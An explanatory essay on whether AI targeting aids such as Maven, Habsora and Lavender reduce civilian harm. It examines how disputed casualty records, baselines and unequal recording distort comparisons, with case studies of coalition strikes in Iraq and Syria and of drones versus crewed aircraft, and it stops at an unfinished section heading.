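# Does AI Reduce Harmful Errors? Testing the Claim When Civilian Casualty Counts Are Disputed

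## The claim that AI reduces harm, and what testing it requires

Armed forces and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can injure or kill people, such as which building to bomb or when a car should brake. Many of them say that AI makes these decisions safer, meaning that decisions made with AI cause less harm than decisions made without it. Testing this claim requires records of who was harmed, by what and when, for both kinds of decision. In war, these records are incomplete, the warring parties dispute them, and the force using the AI often holds the most important ones.

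### What an AI decision aid does

An AI decision aid is software that proposes, ranks or labels options while a person makes the final decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide targeting into four phases: a command sets its goals, staff identify targets and choose how to attack them, forces carry out the attack, and staff assess the result. They judge that AI support for goal-setting is still mostly an aspiration, but that in the other phases it is already here or close. A decision aid might nominate a man as a target because his movements resemble those of known suspects. It might also follow his phone, suggest a munition, or help estimate the damage after the attack.

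The best-documented example is Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, launched in 2017 as Project Maven. Its main software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an operator uses it. The system combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources. The US Middle East command's version had 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person checks the label and selects a target, and the software then compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach it. The person picks one of these, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

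Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input, so a false identification leads straight to an attack. A false identification by a decision aid does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. The distinction is not always clear, and Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages alone. It is also less clear when a person approves every suggestion without looking. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

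Testing whether AI reduces harm requires comparing people who use it with people who work without it. The software's accuracy alone cannot settle the question. A model that labels vehicles well could still make a targeting team worse if the team stops checking, while a mediocre model could help a team that uses it as a second check.

### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

Palantir argues that AI reduces harm by giving operators better information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two tools that the company's engineers showed at an AI expo in Washington in June 2025. The Collateral Concern Check requires operators to search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes, using a standing list of protected sites and any other data the customer adds. Target Workbench can use AI to spot civilians who are only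 passing through, and the operator confirms or rejects each detection. Any protective effect depends on the customer, who sets the search radius, the data and the number of checks. Palantir has since put more emphasis on this argument, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports a focus on civilian protection.

The Israeli military goes further and says that its two best-known tools, Habsora and Lavender, already "reduce the risk of errors" in intelligence analysis (IDF, 2024). Habsora suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine, and Lavender is a database on suspected militants. In the same statement, last updated on its website in October 2026, the military stresses that an analyst identifies every target and a commander approves every strike. The statement gives no error rate with or without the tools. The military also told The Washington Post, for a December 2024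 investigation, that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* makes the most detailed case that AI could reduce civilian harm. The 2023 paper, from an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, draws on more than 2,000 incidents to identify 12 pathways to civilian harm, and finds that AI could at least partly close each of them. Software could warn operators that someone has walked into the target area, or that the scene has changed since staff estimated the likely harm. It could also detect that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one they began following, or identify a red cross on a roof.

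These are claims about what AI could do. The longer study behind them, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), reviews a mistaken strike in Afghanistan and concludes that several such alerts might have helped to avert it. That is suggestive, but an incident chosen because it went wrong cannot show how often the same alerts would be false alarms, or how soon operators would start to ignore them. Lewis and Ilachinski also wrote that they did not see militaries seeking tools to protect civilians. Palantir's check is at least one such tool, though a demonstration at an expo does not provide data on outcomes. The optimists' evidence therefore supports further work on such tools more than it supports the systems that armies have fielded, which are promoted mainly for their speed. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks AI could improve militaries'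 record, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that she sees a tension between that speed and checking thoroughly who is nearby.

By contrast, Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University who studies military targeting, told *Nature* in March 2026 that "there is no evidence that AI lowers civilian deaths or wrongful targeting decisions". Common Dreams (2026), which quotes the remark, reports that Jones thinks the opposite may be true. Airwars, a casualty recorder (an organisation outside the warring parties that documents deaths case by case), found no evidence that an early deployment of Maven in Somalia reduced harm (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). A version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), also found no evidence that Maven improved accuracy.

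"No evidence" that AI reduces harm means the benefit has not been established. If nobody has collected data that could measure AI's effect, AI could reduce harm, increase it or make no difference.

Human Rights Watch doubts that laboratory testing could fill the gap. Its briefing for talks at the United Nations, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that militaries are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them. It adds that simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how a system fails, and that data from one war may be the wrong test for another. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, so it has a position to defend, as Palantir and the IDF do. But there is some evidence that a system's performance depends on where it is used. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in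 an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain, and snow, foliage and decoys also hinder it.

Deployers do directly compare AI tools with people. Two people told The Washington Post that an Israeli audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer. However, the audit covered only one component, and the public knows of it only through anonymous sources.

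### Fewer errors, fewer deaths per strike, fewer deaths

People who say that AI reduces harm are making different claims. The IDF's statement that its tools reduce the risk of errors is about errors per decision. "Minimised collateral damage" is most naturally a claim about civilian deaths per strike. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who supports the Israeli programme, made a claim about total deaths when he told The Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties.

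Each can be true while the others are false. The total is a product:

```
total civilian deaths =
    deaths per strike × strikes per day × days of war
```

CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. To keep total deaths level, a force that sustained a tenfold pace would have to cut deaths per strike by 90%, finish the war in a tenth of the time, or combine the two, for example with half the deaths per strike in a fifth of the days. Misztal's argument relies on the war being shorter. A quick victory can spare lives, but the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when he made the argument, and nobody can observe how long the same war would have run without the software.

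The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, uses the same distinction to criticize the claim. They argue that AI may produce more targets rather than more accurate targeting, and that precision becomes a misleading measure if overall violence grows. They also point out that a strike is precise in the technical sense when it hits what the attacker aimed at, even if the attacker aimed at the wrong thing. Lewis and Ilachinski make a similar point about guided bombs, which don't protect a civilian whom the attacker has mistaken for a fighter.

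Errors per decision and deaths per strike can also diverge because not all civilian deaths are errors. A harmful error is harm caused by a mistake, such as taking a civilian for a fighter or failing to notice a family next door. In other cases, the attacker foresaw the deaths and accepted them. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, but they allow an attack on a military objective that will also kill civilians, as long as the harm the attacker expects is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

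Policy determines how much harm a force accepts, and it can change at the same time as technology. A former legal adviser to the IDF told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level militant. For the Gaza war that began in 2023, the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the figure at about 15 civilians for a low-level militant. The New York Times reported, according to Common Dreams, that the force was permitted to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The IDF says that its assessments follow the law. If figures like these are right, deaths per strike could have risen steeply even if Israel's tools had halved the number of misidentified targets. An exact count of the people in a building would also not prevent their deaths if the commander had permission to kill that many.

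An investigator outside the force has trouble telling whether the staff had counted a neighbour before the strike or had failed to notice them, because the rubble looks the same in both cases. The staff's written estimate from before the strike distinguishes the two, but the deployer holds it. A casualty recorder can therefore often test a claim about deaths, but can seldom test a claim about errors without the attacker's files.

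### Denominators and baselines

Any rate of harm needs a denominator, such as strikes, targets or miles driven. Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by all strikes. The measure is useful, and analysts in Afghanistan tracked it monthly, but it counts a strike that kills one bystander the same as a strike that kills a hundred. The rate also changes with the mix of targets. For example, a force might make 100 strikes on houses, 20 of which harm civilians. With new software, it also finds and strikes 100 rocket launchers in open country, and 2 of those strikes harm civilians. The rate falls from 20% to 11%, even though strikes on houses are as dangerous as before.

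A baseline is what would have happened without the AI, or the record used to represent it. That record usually covers the period before the AI was introduced, but much else can change between the two periods. In 2009, after a study of incidents in Afghanistan, international forces rewrote their rules for air strikes and their guidance for checkpoints there. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. If a targeting program had been introduced that same year, the decline would have looked like an effect of the program in a before-and-after comparison.

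The baseline is sometimes even weaker. Fox News' *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says* supports Misztal's view with an Associated Press analysis in which the proportion of women and children among the dead in Gaza fell sharply as the war went on. That proportion could fall because more men were dying. More seriously, the comparison includes no period without AI, so it cannot test whether AI reduced harm. The IDF had announced by 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, that Habsora had helped it hit 12,000 targets, and Misztal himself describes the tools as routine since 2021.

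A direct test would compare strikes that used the AI aid with strikes in the same campaign that did not, which requires a record of which strikes used it. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said that nothing indicated its use, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says that they have not covered the technology used to choose targets. According to Shabibi, the number of strikes in Iraq and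 Syria that Maven aided remains classified. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the comparison cannot be made, however good the casualty records are.

### What incomplete records do to a comparison

Suppose that the labels exist, the denominator is sensible and the baseline is fair. The casualty records will still miss some of the harm. Their relation to the truth is simple:

```
recorded harm per decision =
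    (true harm per decision × recording rate)
    + false reports per decision
```

The recording rate is the share of real harmful events that enter a given set of records. Leave false reports aside for a moment and divide the figure with AI by the figure without it:

```
recorded ratio = true ratio × (recording rate with AI ÷ recording rate without AI)
```

If the two recording rates are equal, the last term is 1 and the underreporting cancels. Records that miss half of all harmful strikes in both groups still give the right percentage change, but not the right number of people spared. If harmful strikes fell from 100 to 50, such records would show a fall from 50 to 25.

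Unequal recording, a difference in the recording rate between decisions with AI and decisions without it, does not cancel out when the two are compared. For example, if there were 1,000 strikes of each kind and the AI made no difference, unequal recording could still make it appear to.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that truly harmed civilians | 100 | 100 |
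| Recording rate | 50% | 30% |
| Harmful strikes in the records | 50 | 30 |

The records show a 40% reduction in harm, but no such reduction occurred. An auditor could check all 80 entries and find every one accurate, because the distortion comes from the 120 harmful strikes that are missing from the records.

A rising recording rate can also make a real reduction in harm look like an increase. If the AI cuts harmful strikes by 20%, from 100 to 80, while the share recorded rises from 50% to 70%, the number of recorded harmful strikes rises from 50 to 56, an apparent increase of 12%.

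False reports have a different effect because they add to the count without scaling with the true number of harmful strikes. If that number halves from 100 to 50, and the records capture half of the strikes in each group, the recorded counts are 50 and 25. Ten false reports in each group raise the counts to 60 and 35, so the recorded fall is 42% instead of 50%. Equal numbers of false reports therefore make a real difference look smaller, while unequal numbers can create the appearance of a difference where none exists.

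All this matters in practice only if AI influences what gets into the records. There are good reasons to think it does, though they do not all suggest the same effect.

Most obviously, a faster tempo reduces the share of strikes that a staff of fixed capacity can investigate. If the staff can investigate 50 strikes a day, it covers half of them at 100 strikes a day and one in twenty at 1,000. Decision aids also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. According to CSIS, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS presents this as a productivity gain, which it is, but it also leaves far fewer people who have seen the target and could later say that something was wrong. Only the deployers' staffing records and case files could show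 whether reviews after strikes have in fact declined as the pace has risen.

If software wrongly marks a civilian as a militant, an analyst agrees and a strike kills him, the record will probably list him as a militant, leaving his death out of the civilian count. Human analysts also make this mistake without software, but a decision aid can make it harder to catch. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and Human Rights Watch warns that an unreliable inference may be invisible both when someone uses it and in later reports.

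Better sensors, however, can produce more evidence of civilian harm. CSIS notes that before Maven, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Software that searches such footage for people could find civilian deaths that would once have gone unseen, and Blanchard and Bruun list damage assessment after an attack among the uses of decision aids. If the force kept the alerts that CNA proposes, a time-stamped warning that someone had walked into the target area would also be evidence of what the operators knew.

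Which effect is larger probably varies from one force to another. A force's own records cannot settle the question, because recorded harm depends on both the true harm and the share of it that gets recorded. Separating the two requires a second count from someone who does not depend on the deployer for information. Without one, a force that uses its new software to find its own mistakes may look more dangerous in its own figures than a force that uses the same software only to find targets.

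## Coalition air strikes in Iraq and Syria: official counts against ground investigations

In August 2014 a coalition led by the United States began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS), which had seized much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria. The coalition has accepted responsibility for 1,437 civilian deaths in 342 incidents. Airwars' running tally, *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, puts the number at 8,220 to 13,294 deaths, roughly six to nine times the coalition's count, in 1,538 incidents.

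More than half of the strikes took place before the Pentagon launched Maven in 2017, so the dispute has little to do with AI. It still matters for AI because records like these supply the baseline for American bombing. If Airwars is right, the official count includes only a tenth to a fifth of the civilians killed.

### From allegation to closure

The coalition learned of possible civilian deaths either from its own pilots and video analysts, who might report seeing a civilian in the rubble, or from allegations made outside the military by relatives, journalists or groups such as Airwars. *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes the intended procedure. Within 24 hours, a first report went to the civilian casualty cell, a small office at the coalition's headquarters. Its staff compared the date, time and place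 with the records of strikes. They closed the case if no coalition strike matched, if the report was too vague to locate the incident, or if only a partner such as the Iraqi military had struck there. Otherwise, an officer wrote a credibility assessment with help from a legal adviser. Under US policy, that officer came from the command that had authorised the strike.

Some deaths were left out of the official counts before anyone looked for a matching strike. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Razzo spoke fluent English, had a relative teaching at Yale, and delivered a file on the case to the US embassy in Baghdad. The coalition mislaid the allegation and discovered this only after the journalist Azmat Khan asked about the case in November 2016, as she recounts in PBS News Hour's *Report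 finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*. Few families living under ISIS could have pressed a claim that far. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. reconsiders its responsibility for civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria* reports that two people were assessing allegations when the coalition had carried out 20,205 strikes, and that the rules did not require them to visit a site or speak to a witness.

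U.S. Central Command's declassified form *CIVCAS Cell Initial Assessment* (2022) shows how staff sorted allegations. Allegation 1203 came from a video by the ISIS news agency Amaq, which showed dead and injured children in two named districts of Raqqa, ISIS's capital in Syria, in early August 2017. Staff first checked whether the allegation included photographs or video, a general location and a date to within 48 hours. It had all three, so they skipped the questions about the quality of its sources. Without all three, an allegation from one little-known source would have passed only if journalists had interviewed witnesses, and one from several weak sources only if three were independent of each other, so a death known only to the neighbours would fail both tests.

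At the next stage, staff found no coalition strike at the place and time given in allegation 1203, and closed the case for "insufficient evidence to corroborate the allegation". The closure may have been right, since ISIS had a strong motive to blame the coalition for deaths the coalition had not caused. But the lack of a matching strike is weak evidence if the strike log was incomplete or inaccurate.

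The logs had serious gaps. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) is a study that RAND, a research organisation, carried out for the Pentagon because Congress had ordered one. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read a random sample from over 3,000 military documents. McNerney called the Pentagon's data management a "hot mess" in an interview for Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022). The study found that staff sometimes typed strikes into the log by hand, which introduced errors. Some members of the casualty cell had no access to the classified network holding the official damage assessments. When the military replaced the software that stored strike videos, an official had to fly to another country to collect a hard copy of the database. One operator told the researchers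 that data was missing but he could not say how much. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, ten people had to reconstruct three days of bombing before anyone could tell whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building.

If a strike did match, the assessing officer turned to the video. Aircraft are good at spotting a person on a road or in a vehicle, but they cannot see through a collapsed roof, so video reviews miss people under the rubble. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which video reviews had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigations later found them. They also report that military sources helped to identify 168 of the 191 incidents that the coalition accepted, while outside reports supplied 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. They explain that the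 military tends to notice small incidents in the open and to miss strikes on buildings, which kill more people at once. Video was also hardest to find for strikes in defence of troops under fire, which crews launch with the least preparation.

Careful reviewers could therefore still learn very little. On 8 September 2017 the coalition's headquarters, CJTF-OIR (2022), ordered an assessment of an ISIS report that a strike had killed 12 people in a house, eight of them children. Staff identified a planned strike on an ISIS safe house in the Iraqi town of Rawah as a possible match. They consulted the military's own strike log, chat messages, video, legal notes and damage assessment. Two days later a general approved the finding that the report was not credible.

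The formal test is whether coalition action "more likely than not" killed or injured a civilian, which officials interpret as a probability of 51%. Even if every officer applied this test perfectly, adding up the results would give the wrong total whenever evidence is weak. If ten strikes on houses each had a 40% chance of having killed a civilian, the official count would be zero, although on average four of them would have done so. Strikes just above the threshold are overcounted, but a military that cannot see inside buildings will have fewer of those. McNerney and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon use ranges of estimates instead.

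In practice the military applied a stricter test. McNerney and colleagues found that it often rejected reports of civilian deaths because video showed no sign of them, even when the video could not have shown them. U.S. Central Command's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation 1791* (2022), on another case in Rawah, concludes in one paragraph that civilian casualties probably did not occur. In the next, it declares the allegation not credible because there was insufficient evidence to corroborate it. Only the first is a judgement about what happened in the town, but neither adds to the official count.

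The coalition could also rate an allegation "not credible" when it had many sources. In June 2017 a UN humanitarian official reported that strikes on a Raqqa neighbourhood had killed two women and two children. CJTF-OIR (2022) compiled a file with 14 sources, 11 of which blamed the coalition, its Kurdish-led Syrian partners or both. The headquarters ordered an assessment in September, staff found one strike that might match, and in December the coalition rejected the allegation. The sources disagreed over who had fired, which made the allegation harder to assess, and any deaths caused by the partner force would have fallen outside the coalition's count.

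The coalition sometimes changed its finding after closing a case. In March 2017 US forces bombed a school in Raqqa province, believing that 30 ISIS fighters were using it. The military judged reports of civilian casualties not credible because it had no video of any. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed relatives and other locals, and learned that civilians had been living in the school. The coalition reversed its finding after Human Rights Watch sent it the evidence. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) uses the case to argue that although visits by US personnel are sometimes too dangerous, commanders have at other times found safe ways to investigate, including through local partners and aid groups.

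### A sample of 103 strikes

To measure how much the process missed, investigators had to start from the strikes and look for the dead. Khan and the sociologist Anand Gopal did this in "The Uncounted", published by The New York Times in November 2017. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held: the centre of Qayyarah, the centre of Shura, and the Aden district of East Mosul. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), they describe searching these areas street by street and using before-and-after satellite images to make sure they had missed no destroyed building. They excluded buildings that residents had demolished in revenge after ISIS fled, which left 103 air strikes. Khan visited every site.

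Twenty of the 103 strikes had harmed civilians, killing 75 people. Khan told PBS News Hour that about half of those 20 had no discernible ISIS target nearby. This suggests that the attackers had mistaken what they were hitting rather than accepted a known risk to bystanders. The coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths.

The best-known result, from a house-to-house survey of three towns, is that civilians died in one strike in five, more than 31 times the coalition's own rate. Common Dreams (2017) reported this comparison. The coalition's rate, about 0.6%, is based on deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes across Iraq. That total includes strikes the survey could never have covered, such as one on a lorry in the desert, so some of the 31-fold gap must come from the difference in which strikes were counted rather than from missed deaths.

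It is unlikely to explain most of the gap, however. If one strike in five killed civilians in places like these, and no strike elsewhere in Iraq killed any, the official rate would be right only if about one strike in 30 had hit such a place. The coalition had logged some 450 strikes "near Qayyarah", which is already about one in 30 of its strikes in Iraq. That label covers the whole district and not just the town, so the calculation is rough, but it leaves almost no strikes for Mosul, Ramadi or Fallujah. The sample is also large enough to support the point. Treating the 103 strikes as a random sample gives a range of about 13% to 28% for the true share that killed civilians. The real uncertainty is larger because the strikes cluster in three places, but even 13% is 20 times the official rate.

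Khan and Gopal think their sample understates the harm. It contains no strikes from West Mosul, where the fighting was worst, and none from after December 2016, when the US made it easier for commanders near the front to call in strikes. The main local tribe had long worked with US forces, so the coalition probably had better informants there than in western Iraq. Many civilians had left Shura before the heaviest bombing. These are good reasons to expect higher rates in other Iraqi cities, but they don't apply to strikes in open country, where the rate was probably lower. The one-in-five figure therefore describes bombing in towns that ISIS held.

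### Raqqa

The coalition and its Syrian partners captured Raqqa between June and October 2017. Amnesty International and Airwars later built a list of the civilians the coalition killed there. According to Amnesty International UK, researchers spent nearly two months in the city over four trips after the battle, investigated more than 200 strike locations and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. Volunteers compared satellite images to date the destruction of each building. In 2019 the two organisations put the toll at more than 1,600 and had names for more than 1,000 of the dead.

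This project listed deaths rather than sampling strikes, so it gives a total but no rate. The evidence for that total varies in strength. Amnesty verified 641 deaths on the ground, while the rest come from reports with several sources. The organisations did not accept every local claim, as Airwars had found allegations of more than 3,000 deaths in the battle, nearly twice the published figure.

The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) reported that, when the list came out, the coalition had admitted 159 deaths in Raqqa and dismissed most other allegations. McNerney and colleagues later found 178 deaths in the coalition's releases. Even without the deaths established only by remote research, the 641 that Amnesty checked in person are more than three and a half times that number.

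### Whose strike, and whose death

Outside investigators have no access to the strike log, so they have trouble establishing who carried out a strike. The Iraqi air force was also bombing northern Iraq and carried out some of the 103 strikes. Khan and Gopal gave the coalition the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 and asked which were its own. Of the 75 deaths, 21 came from strikes within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike, and the coalition had not acknowledged those deaths either. Khan has said that the one-in-five rate also held among the strikes identified as the coalition's alone.

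The log was an imperfect check here too. The coalition told Khan that several of the strikes were probably not its own, in one case because its nearest strike had been about 600 metres away. She then found videos that the military had posted online, showing coalition strikes in those same places. An allegation about one of these strikes could have failed the casualty cell's matching step, however many witnesses supported it.

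Attribution was easier in Raqqa. Donatella Rovera, who led Amnesty's research, says in Democracy Now!'s *A Death Trap in Raqqa* that US forces carried out more than 90% of the air strikes and all the artillery strikes. At a building where eight civilians died on 28 June 2017, Amnesty's researchers found parts of an American-made Hellfire missile and a guided bomb. Airwars notes that both the United States and Britain had declared strikes in the city that day. This is strong evidence that the coalition was responsible, but it does not show which member fired. ISIS mines and booby traps also killed many people in Raqqa, and researchers had to separate those deaths from the rest.

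Telling civilians from fighters is harder, because relatives have good reason to deny that a dead man belonged to ISIS. To test what relatives told them, Khan and Gopal searched the rubble for tactical vests, ISIS literature and unburied bones, obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on for suspected ISIS sites, and checked each civilian death with health officials, security forces or local administrators. Those officials may have had their own reasons to disown anyone close to ISIS. Gopal believes that air strikes also killed many children of ISIS members, but their families had fled or were in camps, so those children are not in the sample.

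The military seldom explains how it distinguished fighters from civilians. After a US strike at Baghuz, in Syria, in March 2019, anonymous officials told The New York Times that an inquiry had found most of the dead to be enemy fighters. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* notes that the published two-page summary does not include this finding or the standard used to reach it.

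Counting only women and children avoids much of this problem. In the cases that Airwars considers well supported, it counts 1,725 to 2,367 children and 1,123 to 1,464 women among those likely killed. The lower figures add up to 2,848, about twice the coalition's count for all civilians, and misclassified male fighters cannot explain that difference.

### What the totals contain

Airwars works mainly from local news and social media, and grades each event. Its range of 8,220 to 13,294 civilian deaths includes only events for which the coalition has accepted responsibility, or which at least two credible sources reported and where coalition action nearby was likely or confirmed. The lower end is the sum of the lowest death counts that the sources support for each event. Airwars leaves out deaths reported by only one source, and a further 7,870 to 12,564 for which sources disagree about who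 was responsible. Two sources can still repeat the same rumour, and the range is wide because the death toll of many events remains uncertain. Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa 2018* (2018) reports that, in modelling of the battle of Mosul, allegations closely tracked the number of munitions the coalition fired. Invented claims would be unlikely to produce that pattern, although exaggerated ones could.

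The coalition and Airwars also report different death tolls for incidents that both accept. In March 2022 the coalition announced that it had reviewed 68 cases and found 10 credible, with 18 deaths. Responsible Statecraft (2022) compared this with Airwars' estimate of 45 to 166 deaths for the same incidents. Correcting the official record would therefore mean revising the death tolls for accepted incidents as well as adding the missing ones.

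In December 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments covering September 2014 to January 2018. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* reports that the newspaper also found hundreds of deaths that the documents did not include. It found them through ground visits, which raise the same questions of attribution and status as the earlier visits. The military wrote the documents itself, so they do not raise those questions, and they let outsiders see how staff reached each decision.

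The military has disputed outside counts more than it has answered individual cases. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, publicly challenged Airwars' work in 2017. More than a month before "The Uncounted" appeared, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition names, photographs, satellite images and contact details for every alleged death within 360 metres of a logged strike. The coalition answered other questions, but three weeks after publication it had still not responded about these cases. It did eventually admit its mistake in the Razzo case and offered $15,000, which Razzo refused.

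The military can defend its conduct better than its count. U.S. Central Command accepted that strikes had killed 45 civilians in nine incidents, but maintained that its forces had taken all feasible precautions and obeyed the laws of war. In a separate study of Raqqa, RAND accused nobody of breaking those laws and found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, according to *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (Military Times, 2022). A force can meet both standards and still count far too few civilian deaths. On the count itself, McNerney described Airwars' procedures as "very rigorous" and the military's as "flawed by comparison", according to *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022).

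### The penalty for honest counting

A force that investigates more strikes will record more deaths, even if its bombing stays the same. In January 2018, US forces and their partners carried out a ground operation with air support in Al Baghdadi, Iraq. Eight years later, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), submitted to Congress, added eight civilian deaths from that operation. The assessment drew on interviews with witnesses and visits to the site.

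The same thing can happen across a whole campaign. CJTF-OIR's *CJTF–OIR for July 6, 2017* (2017), a monthly casualty release, announced that the coalition had begun assessing 222 old reports from Airwars. That month the coalition completed 141 assessments of new and old reports and accepted 27, which added 119 deaths to the total. U.S. Central Command's *Combined Joint Task Force* casualty report listed 1,321 deaths and 34,547 strikes through June 2019. By March 2022 the number of strikes had grown by 1.4% and the number of recorded deaths by 8.8%, so recorded deaths per 100 strikes rose from 3.8 to 4.1. Each old case the coalition accepts raises this rate, even if no new strike has killed anyone.

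Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Coalition officers often pointed out that they were not bombing as Russia and Syria did. Gopal agreed that the Russian strikes were horrible, but noted that Russia had made no specific claim comparable to the coalition's claim that some 14,000 strikes had killed about 400 civilians. Journalists could test that number and show it to be wrong. If a government publishes no count, journalists have no figure to refute, and a table of official figures would make its record look cleaner than that of the United States.

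An AI decision aid can change the rate at which civilian casualties are recorded by changing the kinds of targets proposed as well as the pace of strikes. Casualties inside buildings are harder to see on video than those in vehicles, so the rate falls when software finds more buildings to hit and rises when it finds more vehicles. A deployer can also get a flattering comparison without falsifying anything, by not looking for casualties.

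McNerney argued that undercounting also hurt the Pentagon, because its estimates were so low that they had damaged its credibility. In January 2022 the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, ordered a new centre for civilian protection, whose tasks included writing reporting procedures. But journalists and aid groups had to work for years before undercounting hurt the Pentagon, whereas an additional death in the monthly release counted against the coalition immediately.

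## Drones against crewed aircraft: an earlier claim of greater precision

Before armed forces said that AI spared civilians, the United States said the same of armed drones. A crew on the ground flies a drone such as the Predator, and people decide when to fire, so its record is not evidence about AI. But the claim has the same form: a new targeting technology does less harm than the older one. In a speech at the National Defense University in May 2013, President Barack Obama called conventional airpower "far less precise than drones" and said it was likely to kill more civilians. Six weeks later, *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (Ackerman, 2013), published in The Guardian, reported that a military adviser with access to classified data had found the reverse in Afghanistan.

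### Why drones might spare civilians

Drones are said to be more precise than crewed aircraft partly because they can watch a house for longer than a pilot can stay in the air, so their crews can learn who lives there and when they come and go. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, add that the video also goes to a team of analysts far from the aircraft. But watching for longer helps only if the watchers understand what they see. In February 2010, a Predator crew tracked a group of vehicles in Uruzgan Province, Afghanistan, and mistook the passengers' behaviour for that of Taliban fighters. When a third vehicle joined the first two, the crew assumed it was hostile too. Two helicopters then attacked, killing 15 to 21 civilians, according to *Playing a blinder*, a post by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations.

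The next premise is that drones fire smaller weapons. Their usual missile, the Hellfire, affects a much smaller area than the 500-pound bombs that jets often drop, so it should kill fewer bystanders if the crew has picked the right target. This advantage comes more from the missile than from the drone, since helicopters originally used the Hellfire to destroy tanks. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, makes the general point that drones and crewed aircraft can carry the same sensors and weapons.

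A drone crew is also in no danger, so it can wait for a child to leave the street, whereas a pilot under fire might shoot or turn back. But Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, raises the concern in Article 36's *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017) that this safety also makes a strike easier to order. Gregory quotes a similar argument from Ann Rogers, who has written a book on drone warfare, that states use drones more because they are accurate and carry little risk. If so, deaths per strike could fall while total deaths rose.

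In his speech, Obama also compared drone strikes with bombing by conventional aircraft, with invasion, and with doing nothing while terrorists killed people. Drones could kill fewer civilians than an invasion of Pakistan and still kill more per strike than jets would. Researchers can use strike records to test only the comparison with conventional aircraft, because they can't observe an invasion that didn't happen or attacks that people killed by drones would have organised.

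### Ten times as likely, per engagement

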